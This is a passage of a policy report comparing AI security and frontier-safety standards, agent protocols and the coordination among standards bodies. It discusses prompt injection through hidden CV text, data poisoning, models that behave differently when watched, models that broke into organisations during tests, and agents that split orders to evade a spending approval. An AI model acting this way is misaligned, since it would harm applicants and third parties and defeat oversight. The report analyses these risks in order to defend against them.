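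If employers install the software on their own computers, a fourth set of rules is likely to apply, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements. ETSI has a large part in this law. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 standards in August. These cover products such as browsers, routers and firewalls, so the recruitment company would need other standards for its software. The first European standard supporting the law appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting its requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's security requirement, provided that the company's declaration of conformity demonstrates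 the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

The company can use much of its evidence for all three AI documents. Suppose it hides an instruction in 400 test CVs, and 12 of them move up the ranking. The test report helps satisfy ETSI's requirement for security testing and belongs under the clause on adversarial testing in CEN's draft. It also shows whether a countermeasure the engineers took from ISO/IEC 27090 works. An inventory of models, datasets and prompts is also useful for all three.

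The company cannot reuse its judgement of the result as easily. Twelve successes in 400 is a rate of 3 per cent, and each one pushes honest applicants down the list. ETSI has the system's operator, here the employer, choose controls by considering their cost and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An employer with a high tolerance could accept the 3 per cent. CEN's draft uses the AI Act's definition of risk, so harm to applicants counts too.

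The company also has to be careful with terms, because the documents define them differently. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets. CEN's draft, which adapts its definition from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, also includes data that the system looks up while it is running. If someone planted a false entry in a database of university rankings that the software consults for each CV, the company would record a poisoning attack under CEN's definition but not under ETSI's. ETSI also classes poisoning as a kind of adversarial attack, while CEN's draft treats the two separately, so two auditors could interpret a summary that reports "12 adversarial attacks" differently.

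Some of the work is needed for only one document. For EN 304 223, the company has to train its staff in AI security, publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and securely delete data when it retires a model. Several of ETSI's other provisions apply to the employer, so the company cannot meet them alone. CEN's draft puts its organisational controls in an informative annex, but it requires the provider to document threats, risks, measures and tests in a form that helps show compliance with the Act.

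### Agents, and models that attack

The example becomes harder if the software is an agent that also reads the company mailbox and sends rejection letters, because the white text could then instruct it to email every applicant's file to a stranger. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the limits on what an agent may do must be enforced outside the language model. If the email program sends only approved letters, and only to the applicant concerned, the attack fails even when the model follows the hidden instruction. Telling the model to ignore such instructions is a much weaker defence, because another cleverly worded text may override it.

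ETSI already requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs. But Nannini and colleagues found that recent research on attacks against agents had come too late to be included in the working version of prEN 18282 they consulted in January 2026. The enquiry draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers threats to generative models in a single undivided clause of about a page, whereas data poisoning and the other attacks named in the Act each have separate clauses on prevention, detection and response.

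All three documents also treat the AI system mainly as the target of attacks. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 excludes AI systems that attack other systems and largely disregards accidents and insiders. CEN's draft defines the security of AI as resilience against "malicious third parties". When Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, no third party had manipulated them. A rule on minimal permissions might have limited the damage, but a company could follow all the advice on poisoning and evasion without reducing the risk of such break-ins.

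### China's proposal on inference

On 1 December 2026, the overseas edition of *People's Daily* reported that China had proposed an international standard on the security of inference services for large models, which run trained models to answer requests. The proposal groups the threats into four areas: the input, the inference service, the output and the infrastructure. Besides prompt injection, it covers context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model draws on for its answer, and leaks between customers who share the same service. If our company hosted its software for many employers, such a leak could reveal one employer's applicants to another.

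The report does not name a committee, but at least two could take on the work. SC 42's working group on computational approaches already has a project on AI inference, TS 25258, according to the 2025 plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. China also has a strong position in SC 42, with 155 registered experts and two of the five working group convenors. SC 27 has the security expertise and has just finished ISO/IEC 27090, which already covers prompt injection.

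SC 27 seems the better committee for this work. A document from SC 42 could easily restate the advice on prompt injection, whereas SC 27 could refer to ISO/IEC 27090 and concentrate on what is new, such as the separation of tenants. Experts on inference would still have to take part. A joint working group, like the one on functional safety, would suit this better than the present liaison between SC 27 and SC 42.

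A parallel European project is unlikely for now. According to ETUC, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request in September 2025. The pause depends on the public enquiry for the requested standards, and the robustness standard had no public draft in August 2026.

### Is the overlap waste?

Those who see the overlap as wasteful can point first to the money and time needed to use all three documents. DIN sells the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 for at least €233.60 and the draft of prEN 18282 for at least €149.80, while ETSI's standard is free. These fees are trivial compared with the days an engineer needs to compare the three texts. Few people understand both machine learning and security, and the committees compete for their time. New attacks appear every few months, so all three committees will have to keep revising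 their documents.

Some of the duplication was avoidable. CEN (2026) states in its report on the EU's standardisation law that it provides its drafts to CENELEC and ETSI, so European bodies can see each other's work. JTC 21 also declined in 2024 to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to ETUC.

The argument for having three documents is that they serve different purposes. ISO/IEC 27090 explains attacks to anyone who develops or uses AI. EN 304 223 gives buyers anywhere a list of requirements to put in a contract, and prEN 18282 is meant to give providers legal certainty about one paragraph of the EU AI Act. The drafters have also borrowed from one another. CEN's draft takes several definitions from ISO/IEC security standards, and ETSI explains how the developers and operators in its standard correspond to the Act's providers and deployers.

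This defence is convincing for ISO/IEC 27090, because a guide can coexist with a set of requirements. It is weaker for the two European texts, because both set requirements for AI security and both would be European standards. Since 30 September 2026, national bodies have had to withdraw standards that conflict with EN 304 223, but this rule does not stop two European bodies from writing on the same subject. JTC 21 needed a text that matched Article 15(5). It could have built that text on ETSI's provisions and added only what the Act requires, although ETSI's standard was still being voted on when JTC 21 was already well behind schedule.

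### Mandates, progress and pass marks

All three security documents have a mandate. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and the members of SC 27 and ETSI approved theirs. But harm that a model causes without an outside attacker falls outside the main purpose of all three.

Two of the three documents are finished, but neither has legal effect under the AI Act. The third, prEN 18282, was still in development, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

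An assessor can easily check some of ETSI's provisions, such as those requiring developers to publish a disclosure policy or release the cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) that let customers verify a model. Others are much vaguer. For example, systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI does not say how many attacks they must withstand or how skilled the attackers might be. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformity.

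CEN promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and its draft has a clause on acceptance criteria. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. That is sensible while defences are immature, though two assessors could easily disagree about what is attainable. A fixed pass mark would not help much, because a system that stops 97 per cent of today's hidden instructions may stop far fewer next year. Full reporting would help more, as it would for other tests, and for security tests it should include what the attacker knew about the system.

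The three documents do not appear to contradict each other, so a company can follow them all. The overlap takes up the company's time and makes misunderstandings about terms more likely. CEN's draft already has an informative annex on related standards. If JTC 21 added a table there matching the draft's clauses to ETSI's 72 provisions, the company could see which tests and records it had already completed.

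## Frontier models: who should write the standard

Three documents cover the security of AI systems, but no standards body appears to have finished one on the most severe risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks on a large scale, or it might escape its developer's control. Most of the written rules on these risks come from the companies that build the models and, in the EU, from a code of practice.

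Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The company wants to decide in advance which test results should stop the release.

### SC 42's project on generative AI

The closest formal document to a frontier model standard is ISO/IEC TS 25568, a draft Technical Specification on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) identifies gaps in SC 42's existing documents. ISO/IEC 23894, the general guide to AI risk management, does not list the risk sources specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for them.

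The proposal names SC 42 itself as the proposer and an Alibaba employee as the intended project leader. China's market regulator calls the project the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). That may be right, but the document is still a draft, and ISO/IEC began the committee draft ballot on 8 May 2026. The proposal's timetable ends on 20 January 2027, which is presumably the target for publication. SC 42 will meet that date only if the comments were easy to resolve.

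ISO's early outline of the document covers more of the severe risks than the title suggests. It warns of "uncontrollable model autonomy", including models that learn to behave differently when humans are watching. It also mentions cyberattacks and easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the clause on catastrophic threats lists obscene content alongside these dangers, which suggests that the drafters had not yet ranked the risks by severity.

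The outline also assigns responsibility for each source of risk. For malicious use, it lists providers and regulators but not the developer of the underlying model, because the drafters thought malicious users were hard to manage at the model level. This exclusion would suit companies that publish models for others to run. The drafters' reasoning is only partly convincing, since the developer decides what the model learns and can train it to refuse dangerous requests.

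Our company would need the clauses on estimating consequences and likelihood, treating risks and choosing controls. In the outline, these were empty headings. The committee draft has presumably filled them in, but ISO still lists its scope as guidance only, so the finished document would contain no requirements for the company to fail. It could still be influential. A Chinese standards expert told *People's Daily* that the country's developers could use the guide directly in product development, content review, model testing and compliance.

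### What the companies wrote for themselves

Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. A typical framework names a few risks and sets a capability threshold for each, such as the ability to carry out a major cyberattack. The developer tests its models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer adds safeguards or holds back the release.

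Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. The standards included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. The two kinds of document have much in common. Both assign responsibilities, set criteria, assess risks against them and choose countermeasures. They differ in how they carry out each step:

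| Step | Risk management standards | Company frameworks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management is accountable, a separate body oversees it, and both need adequate resources | A named person or group is responsible, and most frameworks are unclear about resources |
| Criteria | Consequences and likelihood | Capability thresholds, mostly qualitative and seldom justified |
| Finding risks | A procedure for finding all foreseeable risks | Mostly a fixed list |
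| Analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of risk | Mainly tests of the model |
| Decision | A broad range of options, with a record of the reasons | Specific options, such as Meta's "stop development" |
| Countermeasures | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | Specific safeguards, with few details on how the company will apply them |

The difference in criteria matters most for our company. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years for one aircraft in continuous flight. A capability threshold gives no comparable figure. If the company's model completes 14 of 40 hacking tasks, the result gives some indication of its skill but not of how likely anyone is to be harmed.

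To estimate risk from the model's skill, the company would have to estimate who might misuse it. Suppose 50 groups a year try to shut down a city's water supply, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model and a 3 in 100,000 chance with it. The yearly chance that one of them succeeds rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 3 in 2,000, so the model adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. These inputs would all be hard to defend, but writing them down would at least show outsiders where the company was guessing.

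The added risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's framework refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a baseline, and Microsoft's seems to rely on the same idea. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, our company could include it in the baseline and report a marginal risk of zero. The next five companies could do the same, and the city would still face a risk of 3 in 2,000. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require companies to define their baseline, which would make this reasoning visible.

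The fixed lists can also leave out some risks. OpenAI and Meta consider only risks that are "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable, among other conditions. A slow harm that people could still reverse, such as growing dependence on a model's advice, would not qualify. Under ISO 31000, organisations should look more widely for sources of risk and record what they don't know.

The companies are ahead of the standards in other respects. Anthropic and Microsoft start with a quick check and carry out a fuller assessment if it reveals warning signs. Google gives its models extra tools during tests to see what products built on them could do. Some frameworks also provide for tests by outsiders, which risk management standards rarely mention. Most of the standards predate general-purpose models, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

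Some of the older standards contain rules the companies could adopt today. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically assess how the differences could cause danger. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier ones when deciding what to test, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether they examine the differences in this way.

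The comparison covers only published frameworks, and the companies may do more internally. It is still a fair basis for criticism, because outsiders cannot rely on a procedure they have never seen. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time without asking the people who would bear the risk.

### The EU code as a substitute for a standard

In the EU, a provider can't rely on its own framework alone. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so no such standard is on the way, and the code serves in its place.

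The code's safety and security chapter combines the two approaches that Ziosi and colleagues compared. Its commitments follow the order of a risk management standard, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. The chapter also names four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers set their own levels of acceptable risk but must define them in measurable terms.

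The code also covers responsibility and resources, where the company frameworks were vague. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this commitment, which requires a provider to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four tasks because it found that this part most needed clarification. An assessor could use the checklist much like the clauses of a standard.

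Independent experts wrote the code in less than a year, between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and the Commission published successive drafts for comment. CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to produce EN 18286 and kept their working drafts confidential. The code's drafters did not need the approval of national standards bodies, which made their task easier but also means that fewer countries have endorsed the result.

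The code brings no presumption of conformity, and companies can refuse to sign it. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but the AI Office has to assess methods that the company chose.

### Fifty interviews and a case study on bias

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025), Roberts and Ziosi asked whether traditional standards bodies should write detailed rules for advanced models at all. They interviewed 50 experts from standards bodies, competing organisations such as business consortia, and the governments and companies that use standards. They sought a varied group because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them.

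Their case study was harmful bias in large language models. Bias is fairly well understood in software with a single task. For example, an auditor can check whether a program that ranks applicants gives women fewer interviews than men. A language model is harder to check because it writes text, learns prejudices from a huge amount of text, and can pass them on to every product built on it. SC 42's specification on treating bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, does not specifically address such models. Our recruitment company could use the specification for its ranking software, but it would be little help with a chatbot that gives applicants feedback.

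The interviewees thought international standards could help make language models fairer. Standards bodies have a good reputation with governments and industry, robust procedures, members from many countries and a record of producing influential standards. The interviews also revealed four weaknesses.

Few companies use international AI standards, other than exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001. Consortia and government institutes publish documents that serve a similar purpose, and participants felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification could help, but developers update language models so often that a certificate might soon lose its value.

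Standards committees are also used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, which is difficult when the disagreement is about values. Under a rule of thumb in the United States, possible discrimination is a concern if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. If software invites 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women to an interview, the ratio is 82 per cent and the software passes. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.

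The third weakness is participation. One interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid experts spend 80 hours a week on standards for big technology companies, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some large companies also place employees on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote. But OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. A committee writing a standard for frontier models could therefore lack both the developers and their best-informed critics.

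Finally, ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Faster procedures exist, but they are still slow compared with AI development and allow less scrutiny. Including more people can cause further delay, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions that the committee had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and general procedures. They think more agile organisations should write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test a new model. For example, a standard might require a company to evaluate its model for dangerous skills, and a safety institute or a consortium such as MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, would supply the test. ITU repeated the advice about trailing-edge work in its 2025 report, but it also proposed a joint group with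 ISO and IEC to develop a reference architecture, a taxonomy of risks and a framework for testing in a sandbox (an isolated environment). This would give the traditional bodies some of the technical work that Roberts and Ziosi would leave to others.

Roberts and Ziosi also considered replacing the traditional bodies. Newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded in setting internet standards where ISO's efforts had little effect. But companies needed those standards to make their products work together, whereas AI standards mostly protect other people from harm, so companies have less reason to write strict ones without outside pressure. They also rejected relying on faster procedures, because these could weaken the consensus that gives standards their authority and would still leave the traditional bodies slower than the newer institutions.

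The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but they can't show which is most serious, because the study doesn't count how many people raised each one. Roberts and Ziosi also say that their case is not representative of all advanced AI. Disagreement about values is probably less of an obstacle for our company's model than it is for bias, since nearly everyone agrees that nobody should shut down a city's water supply. People would still disagree about how much risk of this to accept. Slow procedures are a greater obstacle, because a new model can acquire dangerous skills while a committee is still discussing the previous one.

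### The case against leaving the details to others

The most serious objection comes from Roberts and Ziosi's own argument about incentives. If companies have little reason to write strict rules against harm to others, business consortia made up of those companies also have little reason to. Yet consortia are among the organisations that would write the detailed specifications, which largely determine how strict a standard is.

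Suppose a standard requires every developer to test whether its model can attack computer networks, and a consortium chooses the 40 tasks and the pass mark. If it chooses tasks that are too difficult for any current model, every model will look harmless, so all the companies will meet the standard and it will not stop any releases.

The second objection is that a rule that standards bodies should wait until a problem is well established could leave them out when their independence matters most. They can learn about bias from years of complaints, court cases and research, but the first clear case of a catastrophic attack could be the disaster that the standard should have prevented.

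Roberts and Ziosi could reply that traditional bodies would not do much better. Companies also have a strong position there, and a standard that was out of date on publication could give a dangerous model a respectable certificate. This reply is convincing for test tasks, which need replacing often, but less so for the conditions under which organisations write them.

Standards bodies already set conditions for organisations that run tests. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to be competent and impartial and to use valid methods, without specifying how to do a particular test such as measuring lead in drinking water. A similar standard for frontier evaluations could require the organisation that writes a test to disclose its funding, justify the pass mark and answer outside objections. Standards bodies could write this standard now, without predicting what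 the next model will be able to do.

### Safety institutes as suppliers of technical content

Government safety institutes don't sell models, so they seem better suited than business consortia to writing the details. Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies use the institutes as informal partners. An institute would develop and update a test method, and a standard would specify when companies should apply it.

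ISO's drafting rules allow this. When a standard cites a dated edition of another document, only that edition applies, but when it gives no date, the latest edition applies. If a standard cited an institute's test method without a date, our company would have to use the current version even if the institute had changed it the month before. But countries would then be voting for a text that one government's institute could later rewrite. Many would probably accept this only if several institutes maintained the method together.

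In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi wrote that ties between the institutes and standards bodies seemed weak, although two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, had formal liaisons. The clearest progress since then is SC 42's unfinished Part 8 on testing generated text, whose proposal mentions the institutes' joint tests. No published SC 42 standard appears to depend on an institute's test method.

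The United States has brought the two kinds of work closest together. Its safety institute was always part of NIST, and in June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST also publishes "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with a wide range of contributors before a standards committee takes over. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies use this approach more. It could save months of drafting, but it gives the country that writes first a considerable advantage.

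Many countries would have trouble contributing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety, evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. A few well-funded institutes would therefore supply most of the technical content, and participation would still be unequal, as the interviewees complained it was in standards bodies.

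### Agents as a test of the argument

AI agents are a good test of whether traditional bodies should leave new technical matters to others. Suppose a hospital's agent orders supplies by negotiating with a supplier's agent. The two agents need a common way to identify themselves and exchange orders. The hospital also needs limits on what its agent may do. These are separate problems, and so far much more work has gone into identification and exchange than into limits.

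In its 2025 report, ITU found no formal standard for communication between agents, secure connections to tools, or limits on autonomous, self-modifying behaviour. It described the two best-known protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as ad hoc specifications outside the formal standards bodies. A2A lets agents pass tasks to one another, and MCP connects a model to tools and data. A2A came from Google, although ITU attributed it to Microsoft, probably because its source was a Microsoft blog post.

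The companies that created the two protocols have since handed them over, though not to a traditional standards body. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation that December. Competing companies can now develop the protocols together, but countries have no vote.

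This fits Roberts and Ziosi's account of the internet, where companies had a commercial reason to agree. But they wrote in 2025 that there was comparatively little demand for standards that make AI systems work together, which is no longer true because of agents.

Governments and formal standards bodies have also started work. In June 2026, China published a series of national documents on how AI agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another, interact and use tools. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) counts eight documents and classifies them as technical guidance. A Chinese standards institute led the work, and more than 30 organisations took part, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (Zhao, 2026) and *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) count seven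 documents, but the two Chinese-language reports list the same seven subjects.

China is also translating the series into other languages, according to *People's Daily*. If suppliers in some countries follow the Chinese documents and others use A2A, the hospital may need software to convert between the two. This would make ordering gloves less convenient, but the more serious problem would be safety, because one system might not recognize an agent's identity verified in the other.

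*UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ITU set up a group in July 2026 to keep agents identifiable and under human control. The group is called the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group*. ITU is concerned that agents could impersonate people, act without permission across connected systems, or leave too little evidence for an audit. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not issue them.

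IEEE also has its three agent projects, while SC 42 had none as of summer 2026. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The hospital therefore has several efforts to follow, most of which have not produced a finished standard.

### Why a protocol does not limit an agent

A good protocol can show who sent an order but not whether the agent should have sent it. Suppose a hospital requires a manager's approval for any order above €10,000. Its purchasing agent needs €45,000 worth of gloves and asks five other hospital agents to order €9,000 worth each. All five identify themselves correctly and every message follows the protocol, but no manager approves the purchase. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

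ITU's report notes that existing test methods do not capture the risks that emerge when agents interact. It mentions MAEBE, a research framework, as one of the first attempts to measure collective behaviour. A standard could already require hospitals to enforce a combined spending limit outside the agents, since ordinary accounting software can do this. A general test for every way agents might get around their limits together would be much harder to write.

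The EU's AI Act covers agents without naming or defining them. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act deliberately regulates AI systems rather than particular designs. If the hospital's supplier builds an agent on another company's model, the supplier is responsible for the agent and the other company for the model. The draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomously a system operates.

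It is less clear what an agent's provider must do in practice. By early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This reading is strict but sensible, because a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed cannot know whether earlier safety tests still apply.

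### Mandates and finished documents

The mandate for a frontier standard is incomplete. SC 42's members approved the project on generative AI, and the AI Act provides for the code of practice. But the Commission has not requested the harmonised standard that could replace the code. A request would probably be premature while test methods are changing so quickly, except for the parts of the standard that resemble ordinary risk management, such as responsibilities, records and the justification of thresholds.

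| Document or project | Author | Latest known stage | Can a company fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 25568, generative AI risks | SC 42 | Committee draft, May 2026 | No, it is guidance |
| Safety frameworks | Each developer | In use, and open to revision by the developer | Yes, by its own criteria |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Independent experts, for the Commission | In use since 2025 | Yes, if it has signed |
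| A2A and MCP | Projects under the Linux Foundation | In use | Yes, on technical compatibility |
| Agent interconnection series | Chinese institutes and companies | Published, June 2026 | No, it is guidance |
| Focus group on agents | ITU | Started July 2026 | No document yet |

Two assessors could agree on whether a company had signed the code, appointed a risk owner and run its tests, but they might well disagree on whether a model that completes 14 of 40 hacking tasks should be released, because the company chose both the tasks and the threshold. The code requires measurable levels, which helps, but a company could still set them much too high.

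Overlap is a greater concern for thresholds than for paperwork. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies set different thresholds for the same risk, and that some use one level while others use several. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at one company and acceptable at another. If companies stated severity, likelihood and baseline in a common way, governments could see such differences, even if they could not yet agree on the right limit.

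## Attempts to coordinate: ISO, IEC, ITU and UNESCO

ITU, IEEE, the Linux Foundation and a group of Chinese institutes are all working on AI agents, and nobody has divided the subject among them. ISO, IEC and ITU can spot such overlaps through liaisons between committees, a small group that reviews new fields of work, a monthly notice of projects and, since 2025, a shared database of AI standards. These tools spread information, but nobody can use them to stop a document or make a body write one.

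### Liaisons and the coordination group

A liaison lets one committee or organisation comment on another's drafts. SC 42 had over 80 liaisons in November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Some are with outside organisations and others with committees inside ISO and IEC. In April 2023, for example, SC 42 added liaisons with the committees on dentistry, financial services and archives. If the dentistry committee wants to standardise software that finds cavities on X-rays, it can take its accuracy measures from SC 42 instead of inventing its own.

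This only works if someone reads the drafts, and a liaison officer with another full-time job will read only a few of SC 42's 49 unfinished documents.

In 2018 the technical boards of ISO, IEC and ITU's standardisation sector set up the Standardization Programme Coordination Group to catch overlaps before work starts. Under the terms of reference published by ITU, staff alert the group when someone proposes a new field of work. The members say whether the subject concerns more than one of the three organisations. If they broadly agree that it does, they have two weeks to recommend a form of cooperation, such as a joint working group. The boards decide whether to follow the advice.

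By January 2025 the group had reviewed 79 proposals, 53 of which interested more than one organisation (ITU, 2025). It made 39 recommendations, and the boards took up 22. The group calls this number low and explains that some proposals stalled or became part of existing work. Two of the 11 most recent proposals concerned AI, one about telecommunications networks and the other about watermarks and authentic media.

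The group reviews new fields, not individual documents. ISO/IEC 27090 was another project in an existing security committee, so the group would not normally have compared it with ETSI's standard. ETSI, IEEE, CEN, CENELEC and UNESCO have no seat in the group.

### Inside a monthly notice

ISO, IEC and ITU publish a monthly notice that lists individual projects. ANSI's *ISO, IEC, and ITU May 2026 Listings of Work Items Published* (2026) recommends one of these notices to American readers and describes the notice's aims as more collaboration and less duplicate work.

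SC 42's entry in ISO's July 2026 notice (ISO, 2026) is ISO/IEC NP 26741, a proposed framework for describing AI systems that are to undergo conformity assessment. Such a framework is needed because a certificate for our recruitment company's software is not much use if nobody can tell whether it covers only the ranking model or also the university database that the model consults, or whether it still applies after next month's update. SC 42 would write the document in a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

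This notice came out too late for readers to influence the vote. Its lists date from 4 August, and the entry's stage code, 10.60, means that voting had closed, in this case on 16 July. If the vote ran for the usual 12 weeks, it opened on 23 April, and a reader of the April notice could have found the proposal about ten weeks before voting closed.

The notice gives an address for questions but no procedure for objecting. Objections have to go through the committee, where ITU can only comment and a company or charity depends on its national body to object. Even an influential country can fail to stop a proposal at this stage. In October 2024, SC 42 supported a proposed project on machine learning although the United States objected and Brazil abstained, according to a resolution published by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

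Two other entries show how easily work on agents can bypass SC 42. An IEC committee proposed a document on uses of agents in industrial automation, with voting open until 23 October. The notice lists it as of interest to SC 41, the committee on the internet of things, but not to SC 42. ITU's list includes a technical report on communication networks for AI agents. That entry names ETSI and the mobile phone consortium 3GPP among the groups for coordination, but not SC 42. These omissions may not have seemed important because SC 42 had no separate project on agents, but it is the committee with the broadest mandate on AI.

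ITU's list has a more basic fault. It contains 48 texts that ITU had already approved or agreed in July, so a partner learns of them only when they are finished. This happened because whoever ran the search filtered it by date of approval and left the date of first registration at "any time". Filtering by date of first registration instead would turn the list into a notice of new work.

### The standards database

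The AI Standards Exchange Database went online in July 2025 with more than 700 standards and reports, according to Digital Watch's record of the launch, *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Users can search by keyword and industry, and can also see documents under development. A year later, Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardisation bureau, wrote in *AI for Good 2026* (2026) that the database covered ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE, ETSI, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Korean telecommunications body TTA. His list does not include CEN and CENELEC, so our recruitment company may not find EN 18286 in the database.

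In the United Nations' Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments proposed an exchange for information about AI standards, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The resulting database links to each document's web page but does not store the text, so the links for many ISO and IEC standards lead to pages that sell them.

A search of the database for "data poisoning" could return both the ETSI and the ISO/IEC security standards, but the user would have to read them to learn that one sets requirements and the other gives guidance. The database is even less useful for identifying missing standards. If a search for tests of dangerous capabilities finds nothing, there may be no such standard, or the user may have chosen the wrong search terms.

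Part of the problem is how the database classifies documents. According to ITU, its fields for AI use cover the industry, the human activity, the area of application and known use cases. None of these fields records which risk a standard addresses. Adding a field for the risk and another for whether the document contains requirements would make gaps much easier to spot. ITU planned a committee of the contributing bodies to oversee the fields, so those bodies could add both without a new agreement.

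### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025, at a summit on AI standards in Seoul, IEC, ISO and ITU issued a joint statement. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) contains the full text. The three organisations committed themselves to:

1. including "socio-technical dimensions" in their standards, because the effects of AI depend on how it interacts with people and society
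2. deepening the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
3. strengthening an inclusive community to develop and apply AI standards
4. improving cooperation between the public and private sectors on building skills and capacity

The first commitment could change what a standard covers. For the benefits office's fraud software, a purely technical standard would cover precision and recall, while a socio-technical one would also cover what happens to a family after the software flags them and before the investigator decides.

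The second commitment is much weaker, because a good workshop could arguably fulfil it. The explanatory sentence below it goes further, saying drafters should consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system. But the Statement names no committee, deadline or document for any of the four commitments.

IEEE, CEN, CENELEC and UNESCO did not issue the Statement, but they do not necessarily disagree with it. IEC, ISO and ITU are the three members of an existing partnership, the World Standards Cooperation, and IEEE's president had joined their leaders on stage at the launch of the database.

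The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) calls the Statement an important first step that still has to lead to concrete standards. The organisation, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, objects that some existing AI standards refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. Under such a standard, our recruitment company might have to stop marking down parents in a country that bans this, while a customer in another country could keep using the same ranking.

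Little is publicly known about what the three organisations have done since. The January 2026 agenda of ITU's standardisation advisory group listed the Statement "for information". It also included a survey on how ITU's study groups handle human rights, a comparison with other standards bodies, and a response from 30 European countries and the EU. These fit the second commitment well, but the comparison was requested in May 2025, before the Statement existed. Onoe's July 2026 review describes the database and a new group on agents but does not mention Seoul.

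It is hard to identify any standard or joint project that resulted from the Statement. A year is little time to develop a new standard, so this is not yet a failure, but a list of planned projects would have been possible in that time.

### Nobody assigns the topics

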